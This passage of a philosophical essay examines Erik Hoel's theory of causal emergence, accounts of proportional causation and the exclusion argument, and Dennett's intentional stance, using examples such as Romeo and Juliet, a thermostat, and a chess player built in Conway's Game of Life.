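But the modeller can fix this without leaving the atomic level by including the air and the supper from the start. The larger model tracks atoms as they enter and leave Romeo, and it stays accurate as long as nothing else gets in. It has no rule for which atoms count as Romeo at each moment, so the modeller has to supply one, and that rule is a coarse-graining. Without the rule, the model is very hard to use, but its predictions about the atoms are still correct.

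A whirlpool also keeps its shape while the water in it changes, but nobody thinks whirlpools have goals. The turnover of atoms is a good reason to describe many things at a scale larger than atoms, whether or not they are agents.

### Different paths to the same end

A reader suggested that some biological mechanism must get Romeo over the wall. Hoel replied that he wasn't sure why it would matter exactly how Romeo does it, since the details don't matter when a path is multiply realisable. He told another reader that actions without a purpose wouldn't be independent of the path in this way.

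Suppose Romeo can get past the wall by a ladder, a tree or an unlocked gate, and is equally likely to choose each. His desire to see Juliet makes it certain that he will reach her, but gives only a one-in-three chance that he will use the ladder. If someone takes the ladder away, he still reaches her. So his desire is a better candidate for the cause of his arrival than anything to do with the ladder, as in Block's example of Cain and Abel.

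A record of one evening would leave this out, as with the woman's reach for the glass, but an atomic causal model also covers other starting arrangements, including one with no ladder. Someone who ran the model from thousands of arrangements would find that nearly all the runs ended with Romeo's atoms next to Juliet's. The model describes every evening correctly but doesn't group the evenings by how they end, so someone has to notice that the endings have something in common.

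Reaching the same end by many paths isn't enough to make something an agent. A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. James's example requires more, because Romeo may have to walk away from Juliet to reach the gate, and a marble can't climb out of one hollow to reach a deeper one. Perfume can get around a screen, but it spreads through the whole room, while Romeo's detours all lead to Juliet.

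### Correcting errors

Suppose ten neurons send signals to another neuron, which fires if at least six of them do. Each of the ten fails to fire 10% of the time, independently of the others. All ten fire together only 35% of the time, but at least six fire 99.8% of the time. The receiving neuron therefore fires very reliably even though the pattern of signals varies.

Hoel thinks error correction of this sort occurs among neurons but not among elementary particles. On the FQXi forum, he said that an experimenter who studies how one neuron affects another may gain information about causes that isn't available at the level of particles. He doesn't think every average has this effect, and gives the example of rolling a die repeatedly, which produces no causal emergence.

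The description in terms of individual signals gives the figure of 99.8% when we add up the probabilities of all the patterns in which six or more neurons fire. So the finer description is neither wrong nor incomplete. As Aaronson objected, whether it has less effective information than the coarser one depends on how often the experimenter sets each state.

Hoel wrote on the forum that any open system is noisy, as when cosmic rays hit a cell, and that even in a deterministic universe, noise is unavoidable once the universe is divided into separate systems. If so, at least some of the noise in a model of Romeo's atoms comes from leaving out his surroundings, not from describing him too finely. A model that included the cosmic rays would have less noise without being any coarser. Hoel also concedes that causal emergence can't occur in a fully time-reversible system taken as a whole.

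Phones correct errors in the signals they receive, but they don't have goals of their own. Hoel accepts that causal emergence can occur without purposive behaviour, but he told another reader that purposive behaviour couldn't exist without causal emergence.

### The loop through the environment

The part of the argument most specific to agents is about what happens outside Romeo's head. Hoel imagines Romeo's brain in isolation. It still has a causal structure, a set of paths from each state to the next, which might be quite sparse. Connecting the brain to the world could leave this structure unchanged, make it so noisy that every state leads to every other, or add new, well-organised paths.

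He compares this to a neural network in which signals pass only from the inputs to the outputs. Connecting the outputs back to the inputs allows later stages to influence earlier ones. Romeo already has a connection like this, because his brain moves his body, which changes what he sees, which in turn changes his brain.

The effect is easy to calculate for a "brain" of two cells, one sensory and one motor. The motor cell turns on if the sensory cell was on a moment earlier. In isolation, nothing can turn the sensory cell on, so it is always off at the next step. Only two of the four possible states can follow, and the effective information is 1 bit. Now suppose the brain is in a body beside a lamp, and the motor cell turns the head so that the light reaches the sensory cell. The cells themselves are unchanged, but each now copies the other's previous state, so each of the four states has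 a different successor and the effective information is 2 bits.

Hoel calls causal relationships like this one teleological, or apparently teleological, and describes them as breaks in the internal causal chain. Someone tracing causes inside Romeo's brain would find that the chain leaves through his muscles and comes back through his eyes. The brain by itself doesn't determine this part of its causal structure, so philosophers would say the structure doesn't supervene locally. Hoel thinks this may be close to what philosophers have meant by strong emergence, though he avoids the term because many of them think it violates supervenience.

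An atomic model of Romeo's brain in isolation is incomplete and would make wrong predictions about what he does in Verona. But a model of his neurons in isolation would be incomplete in the same way. The two-cell example has no atoms in it, and the isolated model still misses half of the information. An atomic model that included the wall, the light and Juliet would contain the whole loop. So this is a good argument for including the environment in a model of an agent, but it doesn't favour coarse models over fine ones.

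A feedback loop through the environment is not enough to give a system a goal. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the output returns to the input through the air and produces a howl, but the system has no goal. One forum reader quotes Hoel as saying that openness to the environment is necessary for goals but not sufficient. Hoel also thinks that teleology comes in degrees.

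### Can agents emerge from atoms and not be describable as atoms?

Another reader, Bill Stubbs, thought Hoel contradicted himself by claiming both that agents emerge from their microscopic physics and that any attempt to describe them at that level will fail. Hoel replied that "emergence" can mean a process in which something complex develops from something simple, as in evolution, but that he means a relationship between levels. His example is NOR gates, components that turn on only if both inputs are off.

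An engineer can make an AND gate from three NOR gates. Two of them reverse the inputs, and the third combines the results, so that it turns on only if both original inputs were on. In Hoel's sense, the AND gate emerges from the NOR gates because they determine what the circuit does.

This removes the contradiction, because Romeo's atoms can determine his goals even if a different description better models what causes what. But the example also makes "failure" seem like the wrong word. An engineer with only the wiring diagram can try the four combinations of inputs and find out that the circuit is an AND gate. The diagram leaves that work to the engineer, but it isn't wrong about anything. Hoel's sentence about atoms sounds like a stronger claim than this, so Stubbs's puzzlement is understandable.

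### Does the higher level replace the atoms as the cause?

Hoel has defended two views about how causation is divided between levels. He calls one of them supersedence. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) wrote that although the macro level supervenes on the micro level, "it can supersede it causally". On this view, if Romeo's psychology is the level with the most effective information, his desire to see Juliet, rather than his atoms, moves his legs.

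This is hard to reconcile with the effects of interfering with the lower level. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks the sodium channels of nerve cells. A large enough dose would paralyse Romeo while he was awake and still wanted to see Juliet. The paralysis is hard to explain unless the sodium channels had helped cause his movements.

The other view is layering, in which both levels contribute. Hoel says he argued for it in 2016, and it also underlies his newer theory, whose journal version is *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026). Layering suits the brain better than supersedence does. In his newsletter post *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence*, Hoel (2025) points out that we can describe a brain as molecules, neurons, groups of neurons, whole regions or a psychology, and that all of these descriptions seem valid.

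Jansma and Hoel argue that it would be absurd if only the lowest level caused anything, because most of what scientists study would then do nothing, and their theories would be only convenient compressions. But a reductionist can reply that genes and neurons do cause things, because they consist of particles that do. Anyone who spreads causation across levels also has to explain what the levels are sharing. Hoel wants to avoid counting the same causation twice, but the contributions in the eight-state chain added up to far more than a perfect model's score.

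The cosmologist George Ellis suggested on the forum that the higher levels instead decide what to do and the lower levels carry out the work. Hoel objected that if the lower levels do the causal work, they must also have made the decision.

### Agents with laws of their own

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, make the stronger claim that a higher level can have laws that are independent of the level below, and that a change at the higher level can come first and then cause a change below it. They don't think that measures like Hoel's can establish this. An EEG, for example, records the combined electrical activity of many neurons. Nobody can change that activity without changing what the neurons do, so nobody can intervene on it separately to see whether the neurons respond.

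Their solution starts from several higher-level quantities, each determined by the lower level. Different expressions combine these quantities, and a sequence of index numbers specifies which expression applies at a given time. They argue that the lower level doesn't determine this sequence, so the sequence can follow its own laws. When the index number changes, the system has a new target, and feedback control moves the lower level towards it. The targets are relationships between things, not exact positions or joint angles.

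If the lower level consists of the positions of Romeo's body and the wall, it determines whether he is beside the wall or over it, but not which of the two he is trying to bring about. When he hears Juliet's voice, his aim changes from being beside the wall to being over it. This change comes before his body moves and causes it to move until he is over the wall.

However, this independence may depend on what the modeller includes in the lower level. Romeo's position doesn't fix his aim, but the state of his neurons presumably does. If a system is entirely physical, some component has to store the current index number, and a lower level that included that component would fix the number too. The laws would then be independent of Romeo's position but not of his atoms. If instead even the complete state of his atoms left his aim open, two physically identical Romeos could want different things.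 That would contradict supervenience, which Hoel accepts. Ohmura and colleagues say that their system doesn't violate physical laws, which is easier to understand if the laws are independent only of Romeo's position.

They also distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals, and "agent-determinism", in which the agent itself determines what it does. They think philosophical discussions of free will and morality are typically about agent-determinism, while most approaches based on Dennett's intentional stance start with the pursuit of a goal and work upwards. The distinction is useful even to someone who rejects their account of causation, because Romeo's detour round the wall shows only that he can pursue a goal.

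### Free will and the missing calculation

In *Now published*, a post announcing the 2025 theory, Hoel proposes that a person has free will only if their psychological states contribute more to causing their behaviour than the other scales do. This is the "top-heavy" pattern from the eight-state chain. He presents it as a necessary condition, so it doesn't follow that everything top-heavy is free.

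In 2017 he had already called large-scale causation a first step towards free will. He thought it would answer people who say that your particles did something rather than you. He didn't think it would answer fatalists, or people who believe that consciousness has no effects.

The proposal needs some other way to tell which large-scale states are psychological, because the eight-state chain is top-heavy and has no psychology. During an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons fire in step, so a model with only a few large-scale states might score well even though the seizure wouldn't make the person more free.

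Someone would also have to measure the contributions in a real brain. Hoel told Quanta Magazine that the excuse "my atoms made me do it" might be provably untrue, but he also wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet applied the theory to the details of our own physics. In the later post, he says only that it might be possible to design experiments to test the idea about free will.

The brain is far too large for the method that works on eight states. An exact calculation needs the probability of moving from each possible state to every other, and even 300 neurons that are each either on or off have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain has roughly 10^26 atoms. Researchers could estimate the measures for a simplified model of some neurons, but Hoel says that causal emergence is always relative to the levels being compared, so showing that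 neurons score higher than molecules wouldn't show that they score higher than atoms. The claim that atomic models of people always fit badly is therefore an extrapolation from much smaller systems.

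## A thermostat in a room of particles: causes and reversible physics

A thermostat on a wall reads 20°C. One candidate for the cause of the reading is the exact arrangement of the particles in the room, meaning all their positions and velocities a moment earlier. Another is the temperature of the room. Hoel uses this example in the 2025 paper to argue that someone who could predict the reading from the particles would still have a poor account of its cause. The exact arrangement was enough to produce the reading but wasn't needed for it, because countless other arrangements would have had the same result. The temperature was needed. (Some definitions count a thermostat as a very simple agent, but here only the cause of its reading matters.)

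On Hoel's measures of sufficiency and necessity, temperature can score only slightly higher than the exact arrangement of particles as a cause of the thermostat's reading. Suppose a tiny room has only 1,000 possible arrangements, and 100 of them, including the actual one, are at 20°C. The actual arrangement has a sufficiency of 1. Of the 999 others, 99 would also have given a reading of 20°C, so its necessity is 1 − 99/999, or 0.90. The temperature scores 1 on both measures. The arrangement scores almost as high because most of the alternatives are at some other temperature. The philosophers whose work the example draws on ask instead what would have happened in the situations most like the actual one, and this test separates the temperature from the arrangement much more sharply.

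### Causes that make a difference

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too specific nor too general. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo thinks the target's being red caused the peck, and its being scarlet did not. Naming scarlet as the cause wrongly suggests that Sophie would have ignored a crimson target.

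List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn the idea into a test. One property makes a difference to another if two conditions hold in all the relevantly similar situations:

1. If the first property is present, so is the second.
2. If the first property is absent, so is the second.

They illustrate the test with a drug that cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. As the cause of the recovery, "more than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would have worked too. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

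The temperature of the room also meets both conditions. The exact arrangement of the particles meets only the first. If one molecule had been a millimetre further to the left, the arrangement would have been different, but the thermostat would still have read 20°C.

List and Menzies apply the same reasoning to intentions. Neuroscientists at Caltech recorded single neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. Many different firing patterns have the same average rate, so the same intention can occur with many patterns. If the pattern had been slightly different, the monkey would still have had the same intention and made the same reach. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and the exact pattern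 didn't. For simplicity, they assume that the intention always leads to the reach, which the recordings can't establish.

### Where each account breaks the exclusion argument

According to the exclusion argument, if a brain state is enough for an arm movement, wanting a drink has nothing left to cause. By the same reasoning, the particles in the room would leave its temperature with nothing to cause. Yablo, Woodward, and List and Menzies all accept that the physical state is enough but reject step 5, the exclusion principle. They disagree about what is wrong with it.

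Yablo denies that the two candidate causes compete. Scarlet is a way of being red, so nobody thinks that a target's being scarlet prevents its redness from being a cause. A brain state might likewise be a way of wanting a drink. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) objects that mental and physical properties are not related as red and scarlet are. The comparison is easier to accept for the thermostat, because having molecules that move in a certain way does seem to be one way for a gas to be at 20°C.

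On James Woodward's account, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. The exclusion argument suggests a test in which an experimenter changes what the woman wants while holding her brain state fixed. Supervenience makes this impossible, so if the test were required, no higher-level variable could cause anything. Woodward rejects this requirement in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022). An intervention on a higher-level variable changes the lower-level state at the same time. A heater, for example, warms a room by speeding up its molecules, and using one is still a valid way to test the effects of temperature.

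On Woodward's account, the particles can be causes too. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, says that lower-level details can be conditionally irrelevant. For the thermostat, this means that once the temperature is given, further facts about the particles' arrangement make no difference to the reading. We can therefore use the coarser variable, temperature, without making the finer one wrong. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, also thinks interventionism is the right answer to Kim, but complains that Woodward, List and Menzies get distracted by questions about multiple realisation.

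List and Menzies make a stronger claim than Woodward, since the exact arrangement fails their test and so isn't a cause of the reading at all. They also consider a revised exclusion principle, on which a property and its lower-level realiser can't both make the difference to the same effect. They prove that this is true of some systems and false of others:

- If the effect would survive small changes in the lower-level state, only the higher-level property is a cause. The thermostat is like this.
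- If the effect requires one particular lower-level state, the higher-level property may not be a cause. A pigeon that pecks only at crimson targets doesn't peck because they are red.
- Both can be causes if the most similar situations with the higher-level property all have the same lower-level state, and the effect would be absent with any other.

So the exclusion principle can rule out lower-level causes as well as higher-level ones. This may conflict with step 3 of the argument, which says that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If a cause is a difference-maker, a monkey's reach might have no cause at the level of exact firing patterns. List and Menzies can still say that every such event has a sufficient physical condition, and the conservation laws that people cite for step 3 arguably support only this weaker claim.

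### Is this only about which cause to cite?

A reductionist could accept all these judgements and say that they concern which cause to mention. Whichever we mention, the molecules still strike the thermostat's sensor and pass energy to it. Kim similarly replied that mental causation is about causes producing their effects, which he considered a stronger relation than effects merely depending on their causes.

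List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means that the cause is enough for the effect in a wide range of circumstances, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. The example shows that being enough for an effect isn't the same as causing it. But molecules that hit a sensor are not much like the pill, because a physical process connects them to the reading. Kim still needs to define production, but the example doesn't show that no such relation exists.

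The survey article *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* distinguishes three views of proportionality: it could be a condition for a causal claim to be true, a mark of a good explanation, or a rule about what is appropriate to say in conversation. Only the first view would imply that the exact arrangement isn't a cause. Even then, someone could word the exclusion principle in terms of sufficient conditions, and say that the arrangement makes the temperature irrelevant because it is sufficient for the effect, whether or not it is a cause.

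Socrates' death also gives some reason to doubt the first view. He died after drinking hemlock, but another poison would also have killed him. "Drinking poison" is therefore more proportional to his death than "drinking hemlock", yet the hemlock surely killed him.

Proportionality can also favour causes that are too general. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, points out that a pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with electricity. A long "or" statement covering all of these would match the pecking better than "red" does. For the thermostat, the statement might be that the room was at 20°C, or someone held a warm cup near the sensor in a colder room, or the display was stuck. Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's criteria select explanations that are either too low-level or so general that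 they are almost empty. Woodward answers that causes which work through separate pathways belong in separate variables. This deals with the warm cup, but it requires a good choice of variables before proportionality can be tested.

Andersen (2009), in *The Causal Structure of Conscious Agency*, argues that the choice between levels is more than a matter of convenience, because explanations at the two levels explain different things. Andersen imagines a sealed box of gas. Each particle has three coordinates of position and three of momentum, so the exact state of N particles is a point in a space of 6N dimensions. A temperature corresponds to a region of that space. If someone opens a small hole, radiation comes out at a frequency that depends on the temperature. A particle-by-particle account explains how the gas moved from one point to another, but not why it would have given off the same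 radiation from the neighbouring points, which was part of the original question.

Andersen thinks the exclusion argument rests on confusing these two questions, and that mental causes and brain states therefore aren't rival causes of the same effect. This doesn't quite remove the conflict, because a brain state that is enough for one exact movement is also enough for an arm movement of some kind. But Andersen is right that people often change the effect when they change the level. This matters for Hoel's thermostat example, where the cause changes from particles to temperature but the effect is still the reading. When Hoel scores a whole model, the effect changes too, because the particle model has to predict the next exact arrangement of particles, not just the reading. Whether the present arrangement is needed for the next one depends on the laws of physics.

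### A sealed room

Classical mechanics is deterministic and reversible. In a closed system, which nothing enters or leaves, each exact state has only one successor and one predecessor. The room and its thermostat would be such a system if someone could seal them off perfectly.

A model in which every state has its own unique successor gets the maximum on every measure. With n states:

EI = log2 n

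determinism = 1, degeneracy = 0, effectiveness = 1

sufficiency = 1, necessity = 1

A coarser model with m states can't have more than log2 m bits of effective information (EI), which is less than log2 n, and its effectiveness can't exceed 1. It therefore scores lower than the finer model under the original theory and can at best equal it under the 2025 version. This is why Hoel concedes the point for time-reversible systems taken as a whole and, in the 2025 paper, for any model in which each state has a certain effect that no other state shares.

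The temperature is still the better answer to the original question about the reading, because reversible laws don't change Yablo's or List and Menzies's argument. So the thermostat is a good example of proportionality, but a sealed room with reversible laws isn't an example of causal emergence. Accepting the temperature answer is not yet a reason to believe that the temperature model contains more causal information than the particle model.

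The temperature model is worse in that it has degeneracy, which means that different starting temperatures can lead to the same final temperature. Suppose a partition divides the room in half, with equal amounts of air at 15°C and 25°C on the two sides. When someone removes the partition, the air mixes and ends up at about 20°C, as it would have from 18°C and 22°C. The particles have no degeneracy, because their exact motions still differ between the two cases. If someone could reverse every velocity precisely, the air would separate again into the two halves it came from.

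Reversibility also raises a problem about the direction of causes. The exact state of the room at one time fixes its earlier states as well as its later ones, and a model of the sealed room has the same EI when run backwards. Yet turning up a heater changes only the later temperature. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, traces this difference to the universe having begun in a state of low thermodynamic entropy, meaning very little disorder. Given that beginning, the present macrostate screens off the past, so an intervention affects only the future. Ismael considers the asymmetry perfectly objective. If this is right, Hoel's opponents can't simply say that all causation is at the level of exact states, because part of what we mean by a cause depends on a coarser description.

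A real particle can be anywhere in a continuous range, but EI is defined here only for a finite list of states, so a modeller has to round, say to the nearest billionth of a millimetre. Two arrangements that round to the same state can end up in different states after a few collisions, so this coarse-graining makes the model noisy even if the laws are deterministic. For a given time step, a finer grid increases the total number of bits but leaves roughly the same number of bits of uncertainty, so the effectiveness approaches 1.

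### Leaving out the surroundings

No room is perfectly sealed. Hoel argues that a model free of all uncertainty would have to cover the entire universe, and that causation would then disappear because nobody outside the model could intervene. Closed models do have to be large, because influences can arrive at up to the speed of light. Predicting a room one second ahead could require knowing everything within 300,000 kilometres of it, and predicting eight hours of Romeo's evening could require knowing everything out to nearly twice the distance of Neptune. But Hoel's objection about interventions would also apply to every closed model in his own papers, including the eight-state chain. There he imagines an experimenter outside the system who can set its state, and we can imagine the same for a sealed room.

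What happens when a model leaves something out is easiest to see with two bits, x and y. At each step, y stays the same, and x flips if y is 1 and stays the same if y is 0. In symbols, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise:

x' = x XOR y

y' = y

| x and y now | x and y next |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each of the four states appears once in each column, so the system is deterministic and reversible. Its EI is log2 4, or 2 bits, and its effectiveness is 1.

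Now suppose someone models only x and treats y as a coin toss. Whether x is 0 or 1, its next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting x therefore gives no information about its next value, and the EI is zero. All the noise comes from leaving out y, since the laws haven't changed and nothing random has entered the system.

The amount of noise depends on what the modeller assumes about y. If y is 1 only one time in ten, x usually stays the same, and the model's EI is 0.53 bits. If y is always 0, x always stays the same, and the EI is 1 bit.

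The model of x alone also makes wrong predictions over more than one step. If y is 1, x flips and then flips back, and if y is 0, x never changes, so after two steps x always has its original value. A model that tosses a new coin for y at every step gives this only a 50% chance. That model would be right if x met a different y each time, as a dust grain in a breeze keeps meeting new air molecules, but it is wrong for surroundings that keep a record of what has happened, such as the wall that Romeo has already tried to climb.

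Hoel's original eight-state chain can arise in the same way, from a system that has those eight states and a dial with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6. States 1 to 7 form a circle, and at each step the system moves round it by the number on the dial. State 8 leads only to itself, and the dial never moves. The chain and dial together have 56 states, each with one successor and one predecessor, so their EI is log2 56, or 5.81 bits. If a modeller leaves out the dial and treats its position as random, the result is Hoel's chain, in which each of states 1 to 7 leads to all seven with equal probability.

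| Model | States | EI (bits) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain and dial | 56 | 5.81 | 1 |
| Chain alone | 8 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Groups A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When we start from the chain alone, the two-state model scores higher than the eight-state one, so there is causal emergence. When we start from the chain and dial, there is none on either version of the theory. The physical system is the same in both cases, and only the model we call the finest is different.

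Leaving out the surroundings is a coarse-graining. A model of x alone treats the states (0, 0) and (0, 1) as one state, "x is 0", and the other two as "x is 1". It then averages over y, as Hoel's coarse interventions do. Leaving the dial out of the chain similarly puts the 56 states into eight groups of seven. Holding y at 0 restricts the system to some of its states instead of grouping them. Still, on the forum Hoel lists such restrictions alongside changes of scale as ways of making supervenience precise.

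A defender of Hoel could object that scientists never model anything in complete isolation, so noise from the surroundings is a normal part of every causal model they use. This is a good reason to study causal emergence in these models. But in the XOR system, a modeller can remove all the noise by adding y to the model, and no grouping of the values of x would help.

### What quantum randomness would change

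The limit on closed systems depends on deterministic laws, but quantum mechanics may not be deterministic. Between measurements, the quantum state of a closed system changes deterministically and reversibly. A measurement gives one of several possible results, and physicists disagree about whether the result is really random. In theories where the quantum state collapses at random, the same state can have several possible successors. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs and the quantum state as a whole still changes deterministically.

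If the randomness is real, even the finest model of a closed system has an effectiveness below the maximum of 1, and a coarser model might score higher. Hoel points out that chaotic systems can amplify small amounts of indeterminism. The gain in effectiveness can't exceed the gap between the finest model's score and 1, so a little randomness in a very large system leaves little to gain. Randomness also doesn't guarantee a gain in EI, since a symmetric channel can be noisy without any coarser model of it having more EI.

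Hoel didn't want his theory to depend on quantum effects. He told a forum reader that using them to explain agents was like trying to solve one mystery "by combining two mysteries". Without quantum effects, the uncertainty his theory needs has to come from what a model leaves out or rounds off.

### Two meanings of "the level of atoms"

Hoel's claim that an atomic description of an agent always fails as a causal model could therefore be about two very different descriptions.

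One atomic model covers all the particles in a closed region that includes the agent. For Romeo, this region contains his body, Juliet, the wall, the air and everything else that could affect them during the evening. If the laws are deterministic and reversible, no coarser model of that region can score higher on Hoel's measures, so by those measures the claim that the psychological model contains more information than the atomic one is false. Romeo's wish to see Juliet may still be the most proportional cause of his climbing the wall, because he would have climbed it even if his atoms had been arranged slightly differently. But that argument comes from Yablo and from List and Menzies, and it doesn't require the psychological model to contain more information.

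The other description covers only the agent's own particles and averages over everything else. A psychological model could score higher than this description, as the two-state model does once the dial is missing. Whether it does for a person is an empirical question that nobody has answered. But this atomic description is already coarse-grained, and its score depends on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary and how often they assume each state of the surroundings occurs. A higher score for the psychological model would therefore show only that it does better than another coarse description, not that it does better than the full description of the atoms in the region.

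## A chess player in the Game of Life: goals where the lowest-level laws are fully known

Nobody can do the lowest-level calculation for a room or a person, but in the Game of Life a computer can do it exactly. The mathematician John Conway devised the game in 1970 as a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time moves in steps, and one rule fixes the next state of every cell:

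- A cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next step.
- A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is.
- Any other cell is off at the next step.

Life's rule involves no chance, and nothing outside the grid affects what happens on it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses Life as a toy physics in which the lowest-level description predicts perfectly, to see whether a higher-level description can still add anything.

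The simplest pattern that travels is the glider, which has five cells on. Here is one cycle, with ● for on and ○ for off:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ○●○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ |
| Row 2 | ○○●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●○ | ○●○○ | ○○●○ |
| Row 3 | ●●●○ | ○●●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●● | ○○○● |
| Row 4 | ○○○○ | ○●○○ | ○●●○ | ○●●○ | ○●●● |

At step 0, the first cell in row 2 is off but has three neighbours on, so it turns on. The first cell in row 3 is on but has only one neighbour on, so it turns off. Two cells turn on and two turn off at every step, and after four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one further right. After eight steps, none of the five cells that were on at the start is on.

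A glider travels, but Dennett points out that there is no motion at the level of cells, because a cell is a fixed place on the grid. *The Existence of Software* compares this to a pattern of lights crossing a scoreboard while the bulbs stay where they are. Dennett also notes that statements about gliders need a word like "usually", since stray cells can break a glider up, while the rule for cells has no exceptions.

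### Many boards with the same successor

Life is deterministic, like the sealed room of particles, but it isn't reversible. Hoel told a forum reader that causal emergence could occur in a system with gliders, because in most cellular automata (grids of cells that follow a fixed rule, as in Life) different states can lead to the same next state. His AND gates showed causal emergence for the same reason.

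A square of four cells on an otherwise empty grid is enough to show this. The square has sixteen possible states. The five with three or four cells on lead to a full square at the next step, and the eleven with two or fewer on lead to an empty one. The effective information is 0.90 bits for the sixteen-state model and 1 bit for a model with only two states, "at least three on" and "fewer than three on". As with the eight-state chain, the gain disappears if both models use the same experiment.

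Other researchers have measured larger patterns. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) uses effective information to pick out the coarse-grainings of Life that show gliders. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) simulated boards of 15 by 15 cells with two patterns facing each other, and recorded only which types of pattern were present. This record predicted the types present 1,000 steps later better than the individual cells did. The score was 0.58, and any score above zero counts as causal emergence by the paper's definition, which differs from Hoel's.

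None of this involves goals. The square of four cells stores one bit, but it doesn't try to keep it.

### A computer built from patterns

Gliders can carry signals, and other patterns can block them or react to them. According to *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018), gliders alone are enough to build something as powerful as a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program given enough memory and time. Dennett quotes an estimate that a version able to copy itself would need about 10^13 cells. With cells one millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

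Such a computer could run a chess program, and Dennett imagines it playing against itself. An observer could describe the pattern as cells, as gliders and other moving patterns, as a computer that reads and writes symbols, or as a chess player. Suppose a black bishop attacks White's queen. Someone who sees a chess player can predict within seconds that White will probably move the queen, block the attack or take the bishop. Someone who knows only the cells would have to update a few trillion of them over a few hundred thousand steps to predict the move, which is roughly 10^18 updates.

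The cell calculation correctly predicts the exact stream of gliders that stands for White's move, but it doesn't identify that stream as a move, or the move as a defence of the queen. To draw those conclusions, the observer needs a translation from cell patterns to chess, just as Kim needed a premise linking C-fibres to pain.

The chess prediction is riskier, because the program might play badly or debris might hit the machine. If the two predictions disagree, Dennett says, the one from the rule takes precedence. *Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016) points out that even when the rule is known, questions about the final result of a computer built in Life can be undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer them all in advance.

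### The intentional stance

Reading the pattern as a chess player is an example of the intentional stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, contrasts it with two other ways to predict a system. The physical stance uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the system will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial without knowing what is inside. The intentional stance has four steps:

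1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever serves those wants, given those beliefs.

In chess, this method rarely identifies a single move, but Dennett thinks it typically narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. He claims that any system has beliefs in the full sense if this method reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

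This seems to include far too much. Dennett himself raises the case of a lectern said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. It stays put, as predicted. He answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit, so the stance added no predictive power.

### Patterns as short descriptions

If the stance adds predictive power, it must rely on some regularity. Dennett explains what makes a regularity real with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while an instruction to repeat "ten black, ten white" takes far fewer. If the printer gets a few dots wrong, the sender can list the errors and still save bits. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit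 listing, whether or not anyone finds that description.

The pattern can survive a lot of noise. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, giving the position of each would take over 2,000 bits, but an efficient code for the errors needs only about 730:

900 × (0.25 × log2(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log2(1/0.75)) = 730

If half the dots are wrong, no code saves anything on average, and the pattern is gone.

Applying the criterion to the chess game in Life is harder than Dennett suggests. The starting board and the rule together describe every cell at every step, and they are far shorter than the full list of cells. "Rook takes queen" is even shorter, but nobody could recover the cells from it, so it isn't a shorter description of the same data. Dennett allows descriptions that ignore details we don't care about, but he explains the advantage of the chess reading by comparing finding the best move in your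 head with computing trillions of cells. This is a saving in calculation, and it would matter less to someone who could calculate much faster.

### The Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that Martians who could calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street would not need the intentional stance. If having beliefs means being easier to predict by taking that stance, people would have beliefs from our point of view but not from the Martians'.

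Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But they may not see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. If they don't, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern. He compares them to someone who doesn't realise that various kinds of spark plug fit the same engine.

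The Martians predict every event correctly, but they miss a fact about what would have happened if the broker had placed the order differently. Dennett is right that this fact is objective, since the market would have reacted in the same way whether or not anyone was interested. But his example doesn't show that the particle description leaves the fact out. As with the atomic model of Romeo, the Martians could find it by running their calculation from other starting arrangements.

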